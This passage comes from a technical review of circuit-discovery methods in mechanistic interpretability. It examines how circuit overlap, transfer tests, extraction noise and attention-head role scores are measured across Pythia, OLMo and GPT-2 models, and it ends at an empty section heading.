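When each checkpoint is compared with the previous one, the overlap depends on how often the model was saved. In the invented example, keeping only every tenth checkpoint would lower the overlap between neighbours from 0.90 to 0.43. Pythia's checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with about 4 million tokens between steps 2 and 4 and 2.1 billion between neighbouring checkpoints late in training.

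Comparing checkpoints at different spacings also helps to separate the effects of training from extraction noise. As training replaces parts of the circuit, the differences accumulate, so overlap should keep falling as the gap between checkpoints grows. Noise lowers overlap even between close checkpoints, but its effect doesn't grow with the gap.

### Smoothing

The smoothed curve in the Pythia study has a further problem, which is that its formula and its description don't match. The formula is

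$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the Jaccard overlap at checkpoint *t*. This averages two adjacent values and ignores everything earlier. The text instead describes an exponentially weighted similarity with all previous checkpoints. That could mean a running average, which would have $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ in place of $x_{t-1}$. It could also mean comparing each circuit directly with every earlier one and giving the comparisons weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting with the most recent.

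The difference shows up when a circuit changes suddenly. Suppose that most of a circuit is replaced at one checkpoint, so that any two circuits from the same side of the change overlap by 0.9 and any two from opposite sides by 0.3. For the first two versions below, $x_t$ is the overlap with the checkpoint immediately before:

| Checkpoint | Printed formula | Running average | Weighted comparison with all earlier circuits |
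|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At the change | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| One later | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Two later | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Three later | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The size of the dip depends on the version, so "fewer abrupt drops" in larger models is hard to interpret without knowing which version the plot uses. The recovery matters more, because in every version the curve is back above 0.8 within three checkpoints, or about 6 billion tokens, even though the model never returns to its old circuit. High smoothed overlap therefore means that a circuit resembles its recent predecessors, but all of its parts can still be replaced over the run.

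### A threshold that moves with the model

The 80% target is relative to the model's logit difference at each checkpoint. If the logit difference grows from 0.5 at one checkpoint to 4 at a later one, the circuit has to reach 0.4 at the first and 3.2 at the second. A fixed target of 3.2 would be worse because no early circuit could meet it. But with the relative target, a circuit's size can change for reasons unrelated to which edges matter.

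For example, the ranking of edges might stay the same while the strongest edges come to account for more of the model's performance on the task. If the circuit then shrinks from 200 edges to 100, the Jaccard overlap between the two checkpoints is 0.5, even though the earlier circuit contains the later one. The number of nodes in the Pythia circuits is steady in some runs and fluctuates considerably in others, with no clear pattern by model or task.

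### Circuit size and model size

For each task, Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in each model's circuit over all checkpoints and correlated the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for IOI, 0.72 for subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They suggest that larger models spread the same role over more heads.

These correlations rest on very few points, because the standard Pythia models come in only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only the greater-than correlation does. All four are positive, which is some evidence for the trend, but the tasks share the same models and so aren't independent tests of it.

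Bigger circuits could also explain part of the higher overlap in larger models. Replacing one node in a 10-node circuit gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 with the old version, compared with 0.98 for a 100-node circuit. The same small change near the cutoff makes the overlap curve more jagged in a small model.

The other possible reason is density, because circuits that contain a larger share of the model overlap more by chance. The published correlations can't test this, because they use the number of nodes in a circuit and not the fraction of the model's nodes. Pythia-70m has 54 heads and MLP blocks in total, and Pythia-410m has 408. If circuits had 20 nodes in the smaller model and 100 in the larger, density would fall from 37% to 25% and chance overlap from 0.23 to 0.14. If the larger model's circuits instead had 250 nodes, chance overlap would rise to 0.44. Circuit size would correlate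 positively with model size in both cases.

The cap on edges makes the second case possible. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so 5% of the edges is about one edge per node in Pythia-70m and about ten in Pythia-410m (counting each head's inputs as one). A circuit with ten edges per node can include nearly every component in the model.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports Jaccard scores that are almost entirely due to the density effect. Two extractions from the same reinforcement learning checkpoint overlap by 0.78 to 0.80, while random sets of the same size overlap by 0.75 to 0.77. The extractions do have something in common, since their rankings of the components agree much better than chance, but the Jaccard score can hardly detect it.

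Settling the question for Pythia would require the node count of every circuit, the overlap expected by chance for every pair, and containment as well as Jaccard. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a paper on training models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports nearly all of this for circuits from different training seeds. Its IOI circuits have a median edge overlap of 0.53, which is 205 times the chance level, and a median containment of 0.93. Judging by these medians, the larger circuit in a typical pair probably includes most of the smaller one and has about 1.7 times as many edges.

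Two pairs of Pythia models can also serve as controls. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, so the overlap expected by chance is the same in both if their circuits contain the same number of nodes. Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b have nearly the same number of nodes (156 and 144) despite a sixfold difference in parameters. If overlap is still higher in the larger model of each pair at equal circuit size, graph size and density can't explain the difference.

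### Keeping the number of edges fixed

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) avoided the moving threshold by giving every circuit in a model the same number of edges. They continued training pretrained models on invented biographies, each with a birth date, city, university, major and employer. At each checkpoint they kept the top 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, 20,000 in GPT-2 Medium, and 50,000 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. They chose these edge counts so that the circuits would reach over 70% of the full model's performance.

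Node and edge overlap with the final circuit rose steadily in this study. The circuits stay the same size throughout training, so growth or shrinkage can't explain the rise. Steady replacement of nodes and edges still could, because the reference is again the final checkpoint. In GPT-2 small, 8,000 edges are a quarter of the graph, and two random selections of that size would have an edge overlap of 0.14. For GPT-2 Medium the figure is about 0.05, so the heights of the two models' curves aren't directly comparable.

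Ou and colleagues have two other results that don't depend on overlap with the final circuit. One is the entropy of the edge scores,

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)$$

where $P(e)$ is the absolute score of edge *e* divided by the total for the circuit. Entropy falls when fewer edges account for more of the total. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two models. The overlap curves slowed down at the same points. Ou and colleagues conclude that a circuit first forms and is then refined with its wiring mostly in place.

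They also took the lists of edges from four moments in the training of GPT-2 small (the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end) and ran each list at every checkpoint. Late in training, the two later lists performed on average 54% better than the two earlier ones. So at least some of the change in edges mattered to the task, which a rising Jaccard curve couldn't have shown.

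### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, and compared sets of components with the same role instead of whole circuits. They used OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and 160 facts such as the capital of Canada. They found circuits with information flow routes, a method that starts at the output and works backwards, keeping the connections that contribute more than a set amount. It needs no corrupted prompts and takes little enough compute to run on 40 checkpoints of a model this size. It doesn't work on Pythia, whose layers run attention and the MLP in parallel, so researchers can't use it to check the Pythia results directly.

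Hakimi and colleagues sorted the heads by where they were active. General heads contribute throughout the sentence, and entity heads contribute at the subject and the answer. Relation-answer heads contribute to the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, and answer-specific heads contribute to the answer for a single fact. A head needs an average activity above 10% to qualify for a role, and a head that qualifies for a broader role isn't counted in a narrower one. Under these definitions, a relation-answer head that becomes slightly more active across the sentence can be reclassified as a general head even if its contribution to the answer hasn't changed.

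The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, which limits the early overlap scores. General heads increased from 94 to 233, so their overlap could have been at most 0.40, even if all 94 had remained general heads. Answer-specific heads increased from 11 to 99, which limited their overlap to at most 0.11.

Late in training, the overlap for answer-specific heads was still only 0.2 between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model, which means that sets of equal size would share a third of their heads. Hakimi and colleagues cite this as evidence of high turnover, but the last of the 40 intermediate checkpoints is at 838 billion tokens and the final model is at 2,731 billion. That gap is about 90 times the usual 21 billion tokens between checkpoints. The overlap is also about four times what chance would produce.

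The test of distance described above can be applied to the counts of role changes. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, heads left the answer-specific role 654 times over about 20 intervals, or roughly 33 times per interval. They left it 44 times over the single gap from there to the final model, which covers 90 times as much training as one interval. If heads were being steadily replaced, that much training should have emptied the original set almost completely. The small difference between the two counts suggests that many heads hover around the 10% threshold and move in and out of the role from one checkpoint to the next. Slower change late in training could also contribute. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds give the same overall trends, but heads could hover around those thresholds too.

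An answer-specific head had a 48% chance of keeping its role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 72% for a relation-answer head and 95% for a general head. Most of these role changes happened when the model's answers were already good. Accuracy first reached 80% at about 104 billion tokens for facts about places and 293 billion for facts about people.

The paper contrasts these changeable heads with more stable MLP blocks. Hakimi and colleagues caution that the blocks had a stricter activity threshold of 90%, and that a block is more likely to look general because it contains many neurons. There are also only 32 blocks, most of them general, and two random sets of 24 out of 32 would overlap by 0.6. On the measure that doesn't depend on set size, general MLP blocks kept their role 93% of the time, slightly less often than general heads, so the contrast comes from the specialised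 heads.

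## Tests of whether different structure means a different mechanism

When components enter and leave a circuit during training, the model may be starting to do the task differently, or it may be using the same method with different components. Researchers can't tell which from the overlap between circuits, so they have begun to run the circuits they compare. They usually do this with a transfer test, which measures how well a circuit found under one condition works on inputs from another.

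### High overlap and no faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues raised the objection to overlap by testing edge attribution patching (EAP), the predecessor of EAP-IG that uses only the gradient at the clean prompt. EAP had looked good in earlier work because its circuits contained most of the components that researchers had found by hand. But the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

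A circuit can have the right nodes and still fail because faithfulness depends on what passes between them. In a faithfulness test, the input to node *v* is

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, $z_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit lacks the one edge that brings *v* the information it needs, *v* works from corrupted input. Every selected edge out of *v* then passes the corruption on, so a single omission can disable many edges that the circuit does include.

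Hanna and colleagues identify the edge responsible in the subject–verb agreement case, though not in the IOI case. EAP misses the edge from the token embeddings to MLP 0, the first MLP block. So on the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", MLP 0 receives the embedding of "key" from the corrupted prompt, and later components read a singular subject from MLP 0's output. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlaps more than the EAP-IG circuit with a circuit found by real activation patching, yet it is far less faithful.

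Overlap still partly predicts whether one task's circuit will work on another task. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for nine tasks on one another's prompts and found that faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Circuits with almost nothing in common rarely transferred, but moderate overlap is harder to interpret. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.20 on categories. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. Hanna and colleagues also tried measuring the share of one circuit's nodes that the other contains, which can differ by direction, but this overestimated the similarity of several other pairs.

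### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the opposite case, in which circuits differ but the computation doesn't. They chose copying because they needed a task that stays the same while its inputs change. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so there is no pattern to match.

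The inputs differ in how common their words are. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted every token in Pythia's training data and formed four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition samples from all four in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five conditions, sampling new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's pruning threshold using only the control condition, to avoid tuning it to any one band.

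The table shows the average results. The values in the chance column come from applying the formula for random selections to the average circuit sizes, which range from 2.8% of edges in Pythia-1.4b to 30.9% in Pythia-70m.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Overlap by chance | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 42% | 39% |
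| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap by 0.37, while two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. Almost all of the difference between circuits is therefore extraction noise, meaning variation that appears when discovery is repeated on the same model and task. With only one circuit per band, the 0.37 overlap could be mistaken for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different routes. The remaining gap is statistically reliable in all five models, at 0.013 to 0.032, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects. It has little effect on what the circuits can do, as the accuracy columns show.

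Circuits from repeated extractions are equally interchangeable. A circuit is 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another draw of the same band as on its own prompts, even in Pythia-1.4b, where only 21% to 27% of edges appear in the circuits from all three draws.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested parts of the circuits, starting from the edges found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added a band's other edges to this core and measured how much accuracy rose. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on other bands divided by the rise on the band's own prompts, so it is 1 if the edges help every band equally and near 0 if they help only their own. Transfer efficiency ranges from 0.81 in Pythia-70m to 0.97 in Pythia-1.4b, where the added edges raise accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others.

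The test seems to have added back every edge outside the universal core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share, although the paper describes the added edges as those found in one condition only. In all five models, the rise in accuracy on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in a single condition close almost none of that gap. The result still shows that whole circuits transfer, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band. Better evidence about those edges is that 87% to 93% of them appear in only one of the three draws.

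On its own, the universal core (the edges found in all five conditions) retains 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m and only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. So the conditions share nearly all the necessary edges, but counting only edges that appear in every circuit hides this.

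Interchange interventions test a model's activations without relying on a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with words from one band into a run on a prompt with words from another band, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. Each of the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and their success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band.

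However, these figures come from the layer where swapping works best, which is the last or next-to-last layer in the three smallest models. By then the residual stream probably contains the answer itself, so swapping would work however the model had computed it. The experiment shows that the bands end in the same format, but it is weaker evidence that they reach it by the same mechanism. The model's prediction also settles later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones.

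### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

The successful transfers here are informative only if such tests can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten such models, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and removing the MLP blocks after the first layer impaired only the memorised answers, so the two mechanisms were separate.

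In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes, and their transfer efficiency was −0.06. So the procedure can distinguish two mechanisms that use different kinds of component. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to distinguish, and pretrained models are more likely to contain such pairs.

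The tests also have limited statistical power. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that they had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantage they found was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they corrupted the remaining edges, because it disappeared when they set those edges to zero. But zeroing also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear. When they replaced the edges with average activations, the advantage in Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b was about 7 points, though not statistically significant. The circuits could still be slightly specialised.

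ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test would count this as agreement. The test also cannot detect differences in the features that a component passes along an edge.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 between bands. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. In the copying task, rare-word circuits were larger than common-word circuits and transferred better to common words than common-word circuits did to rare words. Neither pattern held consistently for agreement.

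### Keeping every outgoing edge

All the accuracies above come from edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the edges that the discovery method selected. Many studies instead use what Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, which preserves all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them.

The difference can be very large in a graph with many edges. A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and one to the output. If a circuit includes only one of these edges, source-level evaluation still preserves the other 391, so information can flow along routes that the discovery method removed.

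This raised the universal core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4b and by 22 points in Pythia-70m, where a first-layer head has only 46 outgoing edges. The universal core is incomplete by construction, so the inflation would be smaller for a full circuit, which has less accuracy left to gain.

Source-level evaluation would also have hidden the failure that Hanna and colleagues found in subject–verb agreement. The token embeddings are a source, so a circuit with any edge out of them would get back the missing edge to MLP 0. Similarly, if circuits from an early and a late checkpoint both score well at source level, they may rely on edges that neither contains, so the scores don't show that the circuits' own edges are interchangeable.

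### Searching for circuits with little overlap

In the copying experiment, different circuits were a by-product of changing the words. Chen and colleagues went looking for them. Their method starts from DiscoGP, which gives each edge *e* a trainable number $l_e$ and turns it into a probability $\sigma(l_e)$ of keeping the edge. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective rewards subgraphs that do the task alone, contain few edges, and leave a remainder that can't do the task. After finding one subgraph *R*, Chen and colleagues search again with an extra penalty,

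$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where |*E*| is the number of edges in the model. Reusing an edge from *R* now has a cost, so the search prefers alternatives wherever they work.

This search found the two IOI sheaves with 4.1% edge overlap. With all other edges set to zero, each sheaf gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation.

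Their own removal test complicates this. Removing sheaf A from the model leaves 93% of sheaf B's edges in place, along with tens of thousands of others, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below guessing. If B were a second mechanism that worked independently of A, the model should still have been able to use it. Perhaps the few edges that A and B share are essential, or perhaps B works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

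An even smaller sheaf gives a reason to suspect the second explanation. Chen and colleagues found one with three edges that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the token embeddings to MLP 0, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as one that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With no edges into its query or key, the head can't vary its attention by word and should attend equally to every word. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, it would lower the score of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

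If this reading is right, the sheaf solves IOI by counting names, using a head that lowers the right answer's score in the intact model. That would be a different mechanism from the one Wang and colleagues described. But the evidence would show only that the model's weights can support this mechanism, not that the model uses it, because setting everything outside the sheaf to zero creates conditions that never occur in normal operation. Chen and colleagues also judge their sheaves by whether they score the right name higher than the wrong one, so two sheaves can both pass whether or not they use the same mechanism.

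### When circuits fail to transfer

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found many circuits for the same task that don't transfer. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing sentence form, complexity or subject matter. In entity binding, for example, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Some variants differ only in which listed object the question concerns, from the first to the eighth.

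They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 5% of edges. To test whether the circuit for variant *i* transfers to variant *j*, they ran it on prompts from *j* and compared it with the circuit found on *j*:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. Transfer fails if the shortfall $\Delta_{i \to j}$ is larger than the noise estimated by resampling the test prompts.

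| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Its overlap with the eighth object's circuit is 0.41, close to the 0.43 overlap between circuits from different bands in Pythia-410m, which were nearly interchangeable in the copying experiment. Within the study of object positions, overlap also doesn't distinguish pairs that transfer both ways (median 0.54) from pairs that transfer one way (median 0.55), though the median is lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that fail in both directions.

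The clearest evidence for different mechanisms is that each circuit fails on the other's task. One-way failures are harder to interpret, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, because one circuit may contain everything needed for the other's task and more. In Llama, a circuit found on additions with three numbers also works on additions with two, but a circuit found on additions with two doesn't work on additions with three. The model may use the same mechanism for both and extend it for the longer sums.

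### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results differ partly because they changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the rule for copying or the position of the answer. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first may change how the model has to find the answer, and Rai and colleagues cite separate work that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding. The studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transfer in both directions.

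The two studies also score circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure accuracy, or how often the circuit's top prediction is right, while Rai and colleagues measure faithfulness, or how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovers. Accuracy can miss a large loss in logit difference. If the difference in favour of the right answer is 8 in the full model and 2 in the circuit, the circuit may be right every time with a faithfulness of only 0.25.

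Some of the disagreement is over whether to call the same kind of result a failure. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands get 92% of common-word prompts right, but circuits from the two more common bands get only 72% of rare-word prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. By the criterion of Rai and colleagues, it would probably count as a one-way failure, since circuits in that model average 88% on their own band, though rare words may also be harder.

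Finally, only the copying study repeated the extraction for each condition. Resampling the test prompts measures the uncertainty in a given circuit's score, but not how much the score would change if discovery had returned a different circuit. Variation between extractions is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.27, but it could account for some of the smaller one-way failures.

It is also unclear whether IOI has a single mechanism. Both studies discuss work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, these circuits group into families by prompt template, for example by which name comes first. A name-mover head can keep its role while carrying entirely different signals in different templates. Franco and colleagues didn't run transfer tests, so it isn't clear how much these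 differences affect the output.

A result from Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. When they prohibited all three edges of the smallest sheaf, their search could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole, but it could still find good circuits for each order of names separately.

Transfer tests can be hard to interpret because a single circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. In contrast, the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges (98%) were in at least one of the two separate circuits. A circuit that works on two kinds of prompt may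 therefore use a different part for each.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores and then finding one circuit per group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping mostly separated the two variants, and in four of them each resulting circuit clearly covered a different variant. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

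### Comparing checkpoints against extraction noise

Extraction noise has several sources. Chen and colleagues changed only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer. The IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. With EAP, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. Its lowest overlap between two IOI runs was 0.34 when the objective was to match the model's full output distribution and 0.06 when it was only to get the task right.

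*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux and colleagues, analyses this variance in EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite it as showing that the scores vary widely between inputs. An edge's score is an average over prompts. If the per-prompt scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* independent prompts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Edges whose scores are within about one standard error of the cutoff can easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

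The copying circuits show this pattern. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG score, the universal core scored well above the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one band scored below it.

A difference between two checkpoints is therefore evidence of change only if it is larger than the difference between repeated extractions at each checkpoint. Suppose discovery selects edge *e* with probability $p_e$ at the first checkpoint and $q_e$ at the second. Two independent extractions at the first checkpoint share $\sum p_e^2$ edges on average, two at the second share $\sum q_e^2$, and one from each share $\sum p_e q_e$. If nothing has changed, all three are equal. This suggests a ratio that corrects for noise:

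$$R = \frac{s_{12}}{\sqrt{s_{11}\, s_{22}}}$$

where $s_{12}$ is the average number of edges shared between checkpoints, and $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the averages within each. Apart from sampling error, *R* can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the two sets of probabilities are proportional.

Suppose every circuit has 200 edges. Repeated extractions share 120 edges at the early checkpoint and 150 at the late one, and circuits from different checkpoints share 130. *R* is then 0.97, so noise could explain the difference between checkpoints, even though their Jaccard overlap is only 0.48. If circuits from different checkpoints shared only 60 edges, *R* would be 0.45, and noise could not explain the difference.

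The same calculation also applies to the copying study, with word bands in place of checkpoints. Assuming the circuits are equal in size, *R* is between 0.96 and 0.98 in all five models, even though the raw overlaps range from 0.37 to 0.76. For the two rules in the positive control, *R* is about 0.4. *R* doesn't correct for components that discovery selects regardless of the task, so it still needs a chance baseline or a comparison with other tasks.

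The repeated extractions need different prompts if they use EAP-IG, because it gives the same scores every time on the same prompts. Reusing the prompts would make the noise look like zero. The noise can also change during training, so it has to be measured at both checkpoints. Li and Subramani tracked how much the circuits for individual prompts overlapped during the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, and found that the overlap was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. If noise were measured only at the early checkpoint, some of that decline would look like a change of mechanism.

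If *R* is clearly below 1, the next step is to run the early circuits in the late model, at edge level and on new prompts, and compare their performance with that of several circuits found at the late checkpoint. If the early circuits perform worse by more than the spread among the late circuits, the late model needs edges that the early circuits lack. If they perform no worse, the early edges are still sufficient, although the components they connect may now do something different.

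Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each. At that rate, three extractions at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take about 4,500 GPU-hours for one model and one task. It is more practical to use a faster method such as EAP-IG, or to repeat extractions only at a few checkpoints on either side of a suspected change.

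## Matching attention heads by the job they do

Two checkpoints can use different heads for the same step of a task. A role test can detect this by scoring every head on one job, such as copying a name, regardless of its index. The same test works on any transformer, so one can score the 144 heads of Pythia-160m and the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, then compare which jobs appear in each model, when they appear in training, and how much of the task depends on them. The test sorts heads into types, but it doesn't match individual heads in one model to individual heads in the other.

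### How the role scores work

Tigges and colleagues took their tests from earlier work on the types of head they expected to find in the IOI and greater-than circuits:

| Role | What the test measures | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Attention to the token that came after the current token last time | Attention pattern |
| Duplicate token | Attention to the current token's last occurrence | Attention pattern |
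| Name mover | How often the head would promote a name it attended to | Weights |
| Successor | How often the head would turn "Tuesday" into "Wednesday" | Weights |
| Copy suppression | How much of the head's effect comes from lowering words the model already expects | Ablation |

The attention tests use a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice in a row, so that earlier text is the only guide to what comes next. For a sequence of *N* tokens, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the induction score as

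$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

where *t* is a position in the first copy of the sequence and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. In "A B C A B C", an induction head at the second "A" attends to the first "B", which is what it needs to predict "B" again. A duplicate-token head at the second "A" attends to the first "A", so its score uses $a_{N+t,\,t}$ instead.

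The meaning of an induction score depends on the length of the repeated sequence. *Temporal Dependencies* repeats a sequence of 1,000 tokens, while *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) repeats one of 50. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.0007 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. A score of 0.1 is therefore about 140 times the even-attention level for the longer sequence, but only about seven times that level for the shorter one.

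An induction head must attend to the right token and also copy it, so an attention score measures only part of its job. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined these heads by their copying of repeated sequences, because their weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that produced them, tried a probe that measured only attention. That probe was worse at finding the examples that promote induction than a probe of the whole head.

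The weight-based tests have the opposite gap. For the copy score, Tigges and colleagues take the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block, multiply it by the head's value and output weights, and convert the result into logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The copy score is the share of examples in which the name has one of the five highest logits. A random head would almost never rank the name that high among Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but a head could get a perfect score without ever attending to a name in real text.

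The successor test works on the whole vocabulary at once:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output weights, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. The row of $M$ for "3" shows how much the head would promote each possible next token after attending to "3". The test covers numbers, days and months. The score is the share of items whose true successor gets a higher value than any other item in the list.

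Both weight-based tests give the head an input from the start of the model. A head in layer 11 normally reads a residual stream that ten more layers have added to, so the tests may misjudge late heads, especially in deep models.

Copy suppression needs ablation because it depends on what the model is about to predict. After "All's fair in love and", the model may give "love" too high a probability because it has just appeared, and a copy-suppression head lowers it. The test removes everything else the head does. For each earlier token, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. It also keeps only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expects next, and replaces the contributions of the rest with averages. The score is

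$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

where $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the change in the model's output after this partial ablation (measured by KL divergence) and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the change after replacing the head's entire output with its average. If these are 0.04 and 0.10, copy suppression explains 60% of the head's effect. The score doesn't show how large that effect is, so a head that hardly matters can score as highly as one the model depends on.

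### Role scores during training

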